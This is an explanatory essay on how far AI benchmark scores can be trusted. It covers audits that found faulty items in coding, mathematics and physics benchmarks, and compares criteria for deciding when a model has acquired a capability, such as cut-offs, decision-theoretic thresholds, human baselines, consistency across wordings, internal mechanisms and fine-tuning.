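In real benchmarks, far more than 5 percent of the items can be faulty. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and it succeeds if the new code passes hidden tests. Three software developers vetted each task before release, but *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI, gives an earlier estimate that 5 to 10 percent of the tasks had errors.

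OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark in 2024, later audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 percent). Most often, the tests required details that the task description didn't mention. In one case, they only worked if the model had created a function named "get_annotation".

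If those 82 tasks were impossible and the rest were sound, the ceiling would be about 84 percent. But Vals AI's public ranking, *SWE-bench Verified*, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97 percent as of September 2026. That is 15 failures in 500 tasks, so the model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. Some of them may have been easier than the engineers thought. Contamination is another likely reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned an unstated requirement and linked it to a particular release of the software. A rise from 84 to 97 percent on this benchmark may therefore reflect very little improvement in programming.

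OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. Investigators working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1 percent. Yet the best pass rate had reached 80.3 percent, so many of the tasks judged broken must have been passable. For 9.4 percent of the benchmark, the engineers' main complaint was that the tests would accept an incomplete solution.

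Epoch AI has also audited one of its own benchmarks, FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that it developed with funding from OpenAI. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the original 350, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

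OpenAI's audits are a model developer's own, and a developer has a reason to blame a test for its models' failures. Epoch had the opposite incentive, since the errors it reported were in its own benchmark. Independent audits have found similar problems, however. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review six physics benchmarks. They traced 308 apparent errors by GPT-5.6 Sol to their source:

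- 194 came from faulty questions or answer keys.
- 95 came from graders that rejected correct answers. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key said √6P/18, which is the same number.
- 19 were the model's own mistakes.

On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, the model's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 percent after the review. Ansari and colleagues had removed the flawed questions, so the two scores cover different sets of questions. On a condensed-matter benchmark, they kept 49 of the 50 questions, including 29 that they repaired, and the score rose from 61.0 to 87.2 percent.

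Most of these audits began with items that models had failed, so they missed ambiguous questions to which a model happened to give the expected answer. Suppose a model scores 80 out of 100, and ten of the questions are ambiguous, five among its successes and five among its failures. Removing only the five failures gives 80 out of 95, or 84.2 percent, while removing all ten gives 75 out of 90, or 83.3 percent. Choosing items because models fail them also concentrates the faulty ones, as *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports for image benchmarks, so the share of faulty items among a model's failures can't be applied to the whole test.

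METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review code that had passed the automated tests. They would have rejected many of the changes. A maintainer may reject working code for its style, so the rejected changes weren't all wrong answers. Still, correcting a benchmark properly could lower some scores as well as raise others.

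### Disagreement about grammar

Even a carefully checked answer key can conflict with people's judgments. On BLiMP's grammar items, individual judges agreed with the key 88.6 percent of the time. Whether that is a ceiling for a model that speaks English as people do depends on why the judges disagreed with the key. If they made independent mistakes, the majority of a group of five would agree with the key about 99 percent of the time, and a model could do as well. If nearly everybody preferred the "wrong" sentence on the same 11 percent of items, the key would be doubtful on those items, and a model that followed the majority would score no more than about 89 percent.

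Some of the disagreement probably has nothing to do with grammar. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* notes that people rate long, complex sentences as less acceptable even when they are grammatical. It also cites evidence that implausible meanings can affect which of two sentences people choose, and BLiMP's human judges had to make that kind of choice. As an alternative, it recommends sentences from linguistics research whose acceptability large groups of speakers largely agree on.

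Other tasks may have no single right answer. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least about a third of the error on GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labelled with emotions, is irreducible. A model that reduced its error below that limit would be predicting the choices of particular labellers, which isn't the same as recognising emotions better.

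### Rare cases and memorisation

A model may need to memorise individual training examples to gain some of the last points, as Vitaly Feldman argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). Natural data tend to contain a few common kinds of case and many rare ones. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 training examples are each the only example of their kind, and each of these kinds makes up about one in 10,000 cases in the world. Each kind barely affects accuracy, but together they will make up about 10 percent of new cases. If nothing else in the data helps to predict their answers, a learner that relies only on general patterns could lose up to ten points.

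To get those points, the learner has to memorise the answer to each single example. But some of the 1,000 may be mislabelled, and the learner can't distinguish a mislabelled example from a genuine rare case when it has seen only one. Feldman concludes that a learner with close to the best possible accuracy may have to memorise both, even though memorising the mislabelled ones doesn't help.

The argument applies only to cases that the rest of the data can't predict. A model has to memorise "went", because no rule leads from "go" to "went", but it can form the past tense of a rare regular verb without having seen that form. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* similarly distinguishes vocabulary, where more experience always helps, from the structural part of grammar. It reports that two children typically share fewer than 20 percent of their first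 100 words and about 40 percent of their first 1,000, yet children's grammars are very similar by age three. It also objects that benchmarks such as BLiMP mix the two kinds of learning. On a mixed test, a model could have learned the general rules well before its score stopped rising.

An early study found that the remaining grammatical errors were not concentrated in rare words. In *Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models*, Yu, Sie and colleagues (2020) tested hundreds of nouns in GPT-2, BERT and Transformer-XL. They put each noun into 500 sentence pairs for each of ten tasks, such as subject-verb agreement and the choice between "himself" and "themselves". Models that were accurate with a noun on one task tended to be accurate with it on others, and the differences between nouns were partly the same across models. But a noun's frequency explained no more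 than 0.1 percent of the variation. The models were as accurate with nouns that occurred about 100 times as with nouns that occurred a million times.

GPT-2 and BERT could pick up much of the grammar of an invented noun, "wug", after further training on just five sentences. Yu and colleagues call the results a paradox, because nouns that are so easy to learn shouldn't differ so much. But they measured the average size of the model's preference for the grammatical sentence, so the model may still have been right in most pairs for a noun with a low score. And 100 occurrences is a lot compared with Feldman's single examples. The study is good evidence against blaming moderately rare nouns, but little evidence about words or constructions that a model has seen only once or twice.

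### The failures that remain after correction

Correcting a benchmark shows which errors are the models' own. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues at MIT cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks. They inspected every question that at least one leading model got wrong, corrected wrong answer keys and removed bad questions. For example, one arithmetic question stated that there were 14 bags of cookies and then asked how many bags there were, but the answer key listed 2.

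The share of errors that came from the benchmark varied enormously:

| Benchmark | Average errors before | Average errors after | Share caused by the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic stories) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77 percent |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48 percent |
| Winograd sentences (pronouns) | 16.6 | 15.0 | 10 percent |

The last few errors on SVAMP were mostly noise, but those on the Winograd sentences were not. Faulty items can also spread. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from GSM8K in newer benchmarks that reused its questions.

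Some of the genuine failures followed a pattern. When asked which of two events happened second, three models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, gave the first event more than 85 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up the result of a division when it was already a whole number. In one case, it correctly calculated that a school trip needed 737 buses, then answered 738. It made this mistake 20 percent of the time when the right answer was a prime number. These models date from 2024, and newer ones may not have the same faults, but the results show that a model can score in the high nineties and still make a systematic error on one kind of question.

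More recent failures look different. Ansari and colleagues examined 45 physics questions on which GPT-5.6 Sol gave fewer than two accepted answers in four attempts, even after the corrections. In one, the model found the three numbers it was supposed to add, but added their reciprocals. In another, it applied a correct principle about the centre of mass to a projectile that explodes in flight, although the fragments could land at different times. The model made the same mistake in all four attempts at both questions, so these weren't random slips. Missing rare facts don't seem to explain the mistakes either, since the model knew the physics but didn't check what the question asked or whether the principle applied.

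In 2021, nostalgebraist described the mistakes of language models as senseless, and predicted that larger models would make fewer mistakes but not more reasonable ones. But a physics student could easily have made the mistakes that Ansari and colleagues describe. This suggests that the remaining errors have changed in kind as well as number, at least on this sort of problem.

### Whether the last points hold the deepest understanding

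One view is that the last points matter most, because common cases can be solved by imitation and only unusual ones require real understanding. For example, when the nearest-noun model scores 95 percent on subject-verb agreement, the 5 percent it gets wrong are the cases where the shortcut and the rule give different answers. nostalgebraist raised the more extreme possibility that most of the abilities people associate with general intelligence might appear only in the last tiny reduction in a model's loss, before all that remains is randomness no model can predict.

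The other view is that a model learns the general rules first, and what it has left to learn is mostly exceptions and noise. Feldman's argument supports this for data with many unrelated rare cases. The audits support it more directly, since only 19 of the 308 apparent errors in physics were the model's mistakes.

A tester can look for evidence of why a model still fails some items by training it on a few of them and testing it on the others. If the failures come from one missing rule, a few examples should improve its performance on all of them, including items with new words and sentence structures. If the failures are separate exceptions, the model should improve only on those it has seen. If the answer keys are wrong, the model should learn to give answers that experts reject. Testing on new structures is important because BERT learned a new shortcut when McCoy and colleagues added examples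 to its training data.

The evidence so far suggests that the last percentage points represent noise on the physics benchmarks and SVAMP, and real failures on the Winograd sentences. There is no reason to expect the same answer for every test, since the test-maker decides how many items of each kind to include.

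## Criteria for counting a capability as acquired

Reporting whether a model can do a task requires a rule for turning test results into a yes or no. Researchers, teachers and AI developers use several such rules, and a model that scores 80 percent passes some and fails others.

### Better than chance

The least demanding criterion is that the model does reliably better than guessing, which doesn't require deciding what accuracy is good enough. On 200 items with two options each, a guesser gets 115 or more right only about 2 percent of the time, so a model that got 115 right (57.5 percent) would normally pass.

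If passing means scoring significantly above chance, the score needed falls as the test gets longer. On a two-choice test with 10,000 items, 51 percent is enough, and a model could reach that by knowing 2 percent of the answers and guessing the rest. Even the 5-gram model, which relies on counts of short word sequences, would pass easily on BLiMP.

Beating chance can show that a model has learned something relevant to grammar, which is a much weaker claim than that it knows grammar. Evanson and colleagues used the criterion in this weaker sense, to leave out skills that their models showed no sign of learning, and it works well for that.

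### Fixed cut-offs

In mastery learning, students move on to the next unit only after they pass a test on the current one, and the pass mark is often 80 or 90 percent. Roger Brown's 90 percent criterion for children's grammar was a similar cut-off. A fixed mark is easy to apply, treats everyone alike and leaves room for a few slips.

A cut-off also makes the verdict depend on which items the test includes. A model that matches the verb to the nearest noun passes a 90 percent cut-off if only 5 of 100 sentences have a misleading noun, and fails if 20 do. On short tests, luck affects the result a good deal. If the pass mark is 8 out of 10, a student who could answer only 70 percent of all such questions would pass 38 percent of the time.

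In 1978, the educational researcher Gene Glass made the more basic objection that there was no correct pass mark to find. Much of the early work on pass marks had assumed that there was one, according to *Standard setting I Traditional Methods* (2025), a training module from the US National Council on Measurement in Education. Glass called the process of setting standards "judgmental, capricious, and essentially unexamined", and held that the results were either arbitrary or derived from arbitrary premises.

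Most of Glass's critics replied that a standard can rest on judgement without being capricious. Ronald Hambleton, James Popham and Michael Scriven also argued that a flawed standard is better than none. If a teacher has to decide who moves on, a good test with a debatable pass mark will lead to better decisions than no test.

That seems right, but it only shows that people who must make a decision need some cut-off. It gives no reason to prefer 80 percent to 75. Someone who only wants to describe a model doesn't need a cut-off, because they can report the score without a verdict. Glass's criticism still applies to anyone who says a model "knows" a task at 80 percent but can't explain why they chose that cut-off.

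The psychologist Robert Glaser introduced the term "criterion-referenced" for tests of this kind in 1963, and he meant more by it than a pass mark. *Comments on criterion-referenced testing* quotes him as saying that such measures depend on "an absolute standard of quality", but also that the standard is the behaviour that defines each point on the scale. On the second idea, we should be able to learn from a score what a student at that level can do. We can't learn this from a score of 80 percent unless we know which items the student got right.

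### Cut-offs set by use

A cut-off is less arbitrary when it follows from what somebody will do with the result. Suppose a company is deciding whether to let a model enter sums in its accounts. It could trust a model that isn't good enough, at a cost of A, or reject one that is, at a cost of B. If p is the probability that the model is good enough, given its test results, then trusting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A and rejecting it has an expected cost of p × B. Trusting the model is cheaper when:

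p > A / (A + B)

If trusting a bad model is nine times as bad as rejecting a good one, the company should be more than 90 percent sure before it trusts the model. If the two mistakes are equally bad, 50 percent is enough. In 1973, five years before Glass's attack, Hambleton and Melvin Novick proposed using decision theory to set the cut-offs of mastery tests. The probability p is different from the test score, so the company still has to define "good enough" and work out which scores would make it sure enough. But people can use evidence to argue about how bad each mistake would be, which is harder to do with a round-number cut-off.

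METR reports its results at two levels of success, which suit different uses. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long a task can take them before a model's chance of completing it falls to 50 percent, and to 80 percent. In November 2025, it estimated these lengths at 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The longer figure may suit someone who can check the model's work and try again. Anyone else needs the shorter one, or a success level well above 80 percent.

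The gap between the task lengths at which Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds 50 percent and 80 percent of the time is surprisingly large. If the model had been equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, the 80 percent length would have been about a third of the 50 percent length, or 93 minutes. Task length therefore only partly explains which tasks the model failed. METR's tasks have since become too easy for the strongest models, and in May 2026 METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

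When a capability is dangerous, missing it is usually the worse mistake. A developer that wrongly concludes its model can't help someone obtain a pathogen may release the model without adequate safeguards, whereas the opposite mistake leads to unnecessary restrictions. If missing the capability is nine times as bad as wrongly assuming it, the developer should act as if the model has it once there is more than a 10 percent chance that it does.

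A developer can allow for both mistakes by setting two thresholds. Anthropic did this for a set of long virology tasks in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), the report on the model's testing published at release. A score below 50 percent would count towards ruling out a capability that required stricter safeguards, and a score above 80 percent would count towards ruling it in. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored between the two, so the test alone was inconclusive. With a single threshold of 80 percent, the same score would have looked like evidence that the capability was absent.

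A developer should lower the mark below which it rules a capability out when missing that capability could do more harm, and raise the mark above which it rules the capability in when the safeguards are more expensive.

### Human level

Another way to avoid choosing a number is to test people on the same items and require the model to do as well. People who can do a task are the clearest examples of having the ability. Ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys lower their scores too, so the comparison makes some allowance for these flaws.

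Human performance is a problematic standard because it depends on which people are tested. *Criterion Referenced Measurement*, from the educators' organisation ASCD, points out that the same student could be at the 98th or the 30th percentile, depending on how well the comparison group did. Neither percentile shows whether the student has mastered the subject. Similarly, a model with 80 percent on the HANS inference items would be above human level compared with McCoy and colleagues' online participants, but far below it compared with their linguists.

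Human performance can also be too low or too high a threshold. Hardly anyone can multiply two five-digit numbers in their head, so a model that is right one time in ten might match people without being able to do the task. A model that gets 99 percent of easy sums right falls short of people who get 99.5 percent, but it would be odd to say it can't add.

Still, some decisions depend on a comparison with people. A hospital that could have either a model or a clerk sort its letters needs to know which makes fewer mistakes, even if neither has mastered the job. ASCD gives a similar example from schools, where comparing students helps identify those who would benefit most from extra support.

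### A share of the final score

Researchers who study training sometimes compare a checkpoint with the finished model. Evanson and colleagues counted a skill as learned once a model's accuracy on it reached 90 percent of the final value. Final accuracy differs between skills, so researchers can use a relative criterion like this to compare when a model learned each one.

Reaching a set percentage of its own final score can't show that a model has a skill, because every finished model has reached 100 percent of that score, even on skills it never learned. Taking the percentage of the gain over chance instead would at least keep the threshold from falling below chance when the final score is low.

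Whether a checkpoint passes also depends on later training, because the threshold is 90 percent of the final accuracy. A checkpoint with 80 percent accuracy passes if training ends at 85 percent, where the threshold is 76.5 percent, but fails if training ends at 95 percent, where the threshold is 85.5 percent. The checkpoint has the same abilities in both cases. This is not a problem when the criterion is used as designed, to find when a model did most of its learning.

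### A minimum chance of success on each item

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) judge capability item by item. They sample many answers to each item and estimate the model's probability of answering correctly. An item belongs to the model's "feasible set" if that probability is at least 12.5 percent, and to its "null set" if the probability is below about 2.3 percent. They call anything in between transitional.

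The first number is based on the assumption that a user can make eight attempts, which at a success probability of one in eight gives one expected success. The second comes from the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb. If a model fails all n attempts, we can be about 95 percent confident that its true success rate is below 3/n, and 3/128 is about 2.3 percent.

A mark as low as 12.5 percent makes sense when a program can check the answers, as it often can in mathematics and coding, because the user may need only one good answer out of eight. At exactly 12.5 percent, eight attempts produce one success on average, but all eight fail about a third of the time. The mark is useless for items with two options, because a blind guesser gets each one right half the time and would therefore have the whole test in its feasible set.

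Wang and colleagues avoided that problem by using invented kinds of algebra with free-form answers. In one of them, the model adds rows of letters position by position, counting A as 0 and starting again after Z, so that A, C, Z plus B, B, C gives B, D, B. They trained models on single operations by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. They then tested them on problems with two to five operations. Of the problems the original models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6 percent moved into the feasible set, with an average success rate of about 60 percent.

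Some researchers argue that reinforcement learning can give models new capabilities, while others think it only brings out what a model could already do. The first group explains the new capabilities by the way small gains in accuracy on each step multiply across a problem. A model that gets each step right 30 percent of the time will solve a five-step problem 0.24 percent of the time, but at 70 percent per step it will solve it 17 percent of the time.

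By Wang and colleagues' definition, the first model can't solve the problem and the second can. But the first model would have a 27 percent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts and a 91 percent chance in 1,000, so whether it "can" solve the problem depends on how many attempts we allow. Wang and colleagues could reply that a solution isn't worth calling a capability if nobody can obtain it in a reasonable number of attempts. That rule is sensible for users, but it doesn't show whether the training created an ability or strengthened an existing one. The training also made some Llama and Gemma models worse at operations they had previously done well, so an item can leave the feasible set too.

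### Correct in every wording and at every size

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, set a far stricter standard. They start from a rule that applies to problems of any size and write a program that generates increasingly large problems, each in several equivalent presentations. A model meets their standard only if it answers every problem correctly, at every size and in every presentation. They argue that a claim to competence covers all the problems governed by the same rule, including larger and reworded ones.

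One test used descriptions of people standing in a line. The model reads a shuffled list of sentences such as "Amy is in front of Bob", one for each pair of neighbours, and has to say whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The correct answer is yes in half the cases. An equivalent version of each list reverses some of the sentences, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles them again. Six models answered 200 pairs of original and equivalent lists at each of nine sizes, from 4 people to 1,024.

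With two presentations, there are three possible results for each problem. The model can be right on both, wrong on both, or right on only one. These shares add up to 100 percent, and they determine the average accuracy:

average accuracy = share both right + ½ × share one right

GPT-4.1 did almost perfectly on short lines and much worse on long ones:

| People in the line | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Average accuracy |
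|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.0 percent | 2.5 percent | 0.5 percent | 98.3 percent |
| 1,024 | 56.8 percent | 32.7 percent | 10.5 percent | 73.1 percent |

The percentages cover only valid pairs, in which both answers were a readable yes or no. At n = 1,024, GPT-4.1's accuracy was 77.5 percent on the original wording and 68.5 percent on the reworded version, but it got both versions right only 56.8 percent of the time. The score on the original wording alone therefore overstates how many problems it solved regardless of wording. If success on the two versions had been unrelated, it would have got both right about 53 percent of the time, so success on one version only weakly predicted success on the other.

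Some of the disagreement was random, because the models didn't always give the same answer to the same prompt. Across all sizes, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 96.4 percent of the time when Jiang and Zhai repeated the original prompt, and 87.9 percent of the time when they used the equivalent one. Most of its inconsistency therefore seems to come from the change in presentation. Changing the order of the sentences hardly mattered, but turning every sentence round as well lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by another 9 points.

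The choice of words mattered even more. When "left of" and "right of" replaced "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version, averaged over all sizes, fell from 93.1 to 70.9 percent, and it answered yes to 78 percent of the questions. Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy rose from 81.4 to 86.2 percent, so which model ranked higher depended on the wording.

Written reasoning helped a lot. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 averaged more than 99 percent on both the original and reworded versions with up to 1,024 people. In a separate test with 2,048 people, it scored 94.0 percent on the original version and 65.0 percent on the reworded one. That test also used a different method of rewording, so the extra length may not be the only cause of the drop.

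These results are weaker evidence about reasoning than the task's name suggests. A person at the end of the line appears in only one sentence, so a model can answer the question from that sentence without working out the rest of the order. Jiang and Zhai acknowledge this and don't claim that their test isolates multi-step reasoning.

A model can also pass for the wrong reason if every presentation contains the same clue. An earlier version of the test listed everyone's name in the order in which they stood. After training on such problems, a small Qwen model scored 100.0 percent on the original presentation and 99.9 percent on the equivalent one, but its scores fell to 62.3 and 66.1 percent when the names were shuffled. This shortcut would not have been visible from the first two scores, so being right in every presentation is more convincing when the presentations vary more.

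### Whether any human would pass

Jiang and Zhai didn't test people, but probably nobody would meet their condition. Someone who answered correctly 99.9 percent of the time would have less than a 3 percent chance of getting through all 3,600 questions (two for each of 1,800 pairs) without a mistake. Most people would also lose track of a thousand sentences unless they could take notes or search the text.

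A condition that requires flawless answers is awkward here because Jiang and Zhai base their approach on Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, which allows for mistakes by people who know the grammar. In DINA's terms, the condition allows no slips.

A natural reply is that nobody has to use the condition as a pass mark. Jiang and Zhai say that a finite test can show that a model fails, but not that it is competent, and they report how the share of pairs with both answers right changes with size. They chose not to report the size at which a model first drops below some cut-off, because that size can be very unstable. For GPT-5, they calculated that a new test with 200 pairs at each size would find the first drop below 85 percent consistency at the same size only half the time.

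A tester could compare models with people by giving both the same reworded questions and letting both write notes. If people, like GPT-4.1, answered only one of the two versions correctly for a third of the longest problems, we would blame memory and attention. If people nearly always answered both versions correctly, GPT-4.1's inconsistency would be better evidence that it lacked something people have.

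### The right internal mechanism

All of these criteria depend only on a model's answers. Harding and Sharadin note that a tester could instead set a requirement for the model's internal states, such as that they represent a particular property of the input while the model does the task. This is attractive because two models can give the same answers by different methods, and only one of those methods may keep working on new problems.

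Jiang and Zhai looked inside Qwen3.5-9B as it solved problems with up to 32 people. In the front-and-behind version, the model answered yes 96 percent of the time, so its accuracy on the original wording was only 55.5 percent. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the right answer from the numbers inside the model, and it separated the yes problems from the no problems almost perfectly. Those numbers contained the information needed to answer correctly, but the model's bias toward "yes" seems to have outweighed it.

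A criterion that required only the presence of the right information would count this model as able to do the task, even though the model would be useless to anyone who asked it a question. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. A tester can get better evidence by altering the internal values and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. Jiang and Zhai tried this by disabling four small components in a related model, Qwen3-8B. Its answers to the two versions then agreed 93 percent of the time, up from 81 percent, but its accuracy on the original version fell from 64.5 to 59.0 percent. The components had helped the model answer correctly, and disabling them made it more consistent partly by making it give the same wrong answer to both versions more often.

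A criterion based on mechanism also requires deciding which mechanisms count. A model might get every sum right using a method that no school teaches, and it would be strange to deny that it could add. Evidence about mechanisms seems most useful for predicting where a model will fail. If a model makes each verb agree with the nearest noun, we know to test sentences where that noun isn't the subject. Finding that it tracks the subject instead would give us a reason to expect success on sentences nobody has tried.

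### Success after slight fine-tuning

If a model does well on a task after very little extra training, it may already have had the ability. The training would have been too short to teach the task, so it must have led the model to use something it had already learned. This criterion extends the conditional analysis of capability by allowing small changes to the model.

Qwen3.5-9B looks like such a case. Jiang and Zhai trained it by reinforcement learning on 600 ordering problems that used other relations, such as "older than". Only 28 of the 600 training steps gave it anything to learn from, because on the others its sampled answers to each prompt were either all correct or all wrong. Yet its accuracy on the original front-and-behind problems, averaged over all sizes, rose from 55.6 to 81.2 percent, and to 78.1 percent in a second run.

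But training the same model on 45,600 examples with the right answers supplied barely improved its accuracy on front and behind (56.4 percent), although the model learned the relations in those examples perfectly. A tester who had tried only this method would have concluded that the model lacked the ability. As with prompts, one failure to bring out a capability is weak evidence that a model lacks it.

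Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a low score with an even simpler cause. After they continued a model's pretraining, its score on BIG-Bench Hard fell by almost half, to 25.1 percent. The model often gave the correct answer and then kept writing, because a mistake in the training setup had stopped it from learning when to end its text. The low score had looked like a loss of reasoning ability, but when they corrected the mistake and trained the model on the same data, it scored 66.4 percent.

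This criterion's weak point is its assumption that a little training can't teach much. Yu and colleagues used five sentences to teach models to use "wug", a word the models can't have known beforehand. As with detailed instructions, a tester can check for this by training the model on an invented task of similar difficulty. If the model learns the invented task just as quickly, its success on the real one may only show that it learns fast.

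For some purposes, it hardly matters whether a model already has a capability or would gain it with a little training. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can fine-tune it, so a dangerous capability that takes an hour of training to appear is nearly as worrying as one that is already there.

### One model, different verdicts

A hypothetical model takes a test of subject-verb agreement with 200 two-option items. It answers 141 of the 150 simple items correctly (94 percent) and 19 of the 50 hard items, which have a misleading noun before the verb (38 percent). Its overall accuracy is 80 percent. When the tester presents each item in two equivalent ways, the model gets both versions right for 70 percent of the items, one for 20 percent, and neither for 10 percent.

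| Criterion | Verdict | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Better than chance | Pass | 160 right, when 115 would be enough |
| 80 percent cut-off | Just passes | The 95 percent interval runs from 74 to 85 percent |
| 90 percent cut-off | Fail | The whole interval is below 90 |
| Human level | Depends on the people | Passes if they average 76 percent, fails if they average 97 |
| 90 percent of final score | Depends on later training | Passes if the final score is 85 percent, fails if it is 95 |
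| 12.5 percent success on each item | Not informative | A blind guesser would pass |
| Right in every presentation | Fail | At least one wrong answer on 60 of the 200 items |
| Right mechanism | Unknown | Nobody has looked inside the model |
| Slight fine-tuning | Unknown | Nobody has trained it further |

The clear verdicts are compatible because each concerns a different question. The model has learned something about agreement, makes too many mistakes to meet a 90 percent standard, and doesn't reliably give the same answer when the wording changes.

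The results for the two presentations add little evidence of inconsistency beyond the difference between simple and hard sentences. If the model had an independent 94 percent chance of being right on each presentation of a simple item and a 38 percent chance on each presentation of a hard one, we would expect it to be right on both presentations for about 70 percent of the items, on one for 20 percent and on neither for 10 percent. The main thing to explain is why it does so badly on the hard sentences. Its 38 percent there is below chance, but guessing would produce a score that low about one time in seventeen, so 50 items are too few to tell whether it is guessing or following the wrong noun.

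### Narrowing the description of the task

The score of 80 percent doesn't describe the model's performance on either kind of sentence well. If we define the task as agreement in simple sentences, the same model scores 94 percent, with an interval from 89 to 97, so it comfortably passes the 80 percent cut-off and also meets the 90 percent one. Instead of "partly able to make verbs agree", we can describe the model as "nearly always able to make verbs agree when no other noun intervenes, and no better than chance when one does", which gives a user much more information.

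Li and colleagues propose the "capability slice" as a unit for describing capabilities. Items in a slice share the information the model has to work from, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it, and the form the answer must take. A slice is narrower than a benchmark but contains enough items to give a stable score. It can also include items from several benchmarks, since different tests may contain the same kind of problem.

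Evidence from children suggests that broad scores can miss differences in specific skills. Heckman and Zhou compared pass rates on narrowly defined skills with scores on the Denver test, a standard measure of child development. Most correlations were in the expected direction, but none was above 0.12. They also rejected the hypothesis that broad scores measure skill on the same scale in different children, even among children who were comparable on the detailed measures.

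A tester can also narrow a task by separating its steps. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models that accept images and video on problems divided into smaller questions. For example, a model might have to work out where a camera was before it could put several pictures in order. When the researchers gave the models the correct answers to the earlier questions, most errors on questions about space and time remained, but errors on the reasoning questions fell by 54 percent. Many of the apparent reasoning failures had therefore begun at an earlier step. However, 10 of the 12 models also did better on the reasoning questions when the supplied answers were wrong, so some of the improvement may have come from showing the models how to divide up the problem.

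A tester could make a model appear to have mastered a task by narrowing the task until it excludes every item the model failed. To prevent this, the tester should define the narrower task by features that anyone can see before the model answers, such as whether a noun comes between the subject and the verb, and then confirm the result on new items. A user who can recognise those features will also know when to trust the model.

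Even an honestly narrowed description of a capability may leave out the cases that matter most. On simple sentences, the nearest-noun shortcut and the real agreement rule give the same answers. The hypothetical model's 94 percent is good evidence that it can handle simple sentences, but judging whether it knows the agreement rule requires its results on the 50 sentences that the narrower description excludes.
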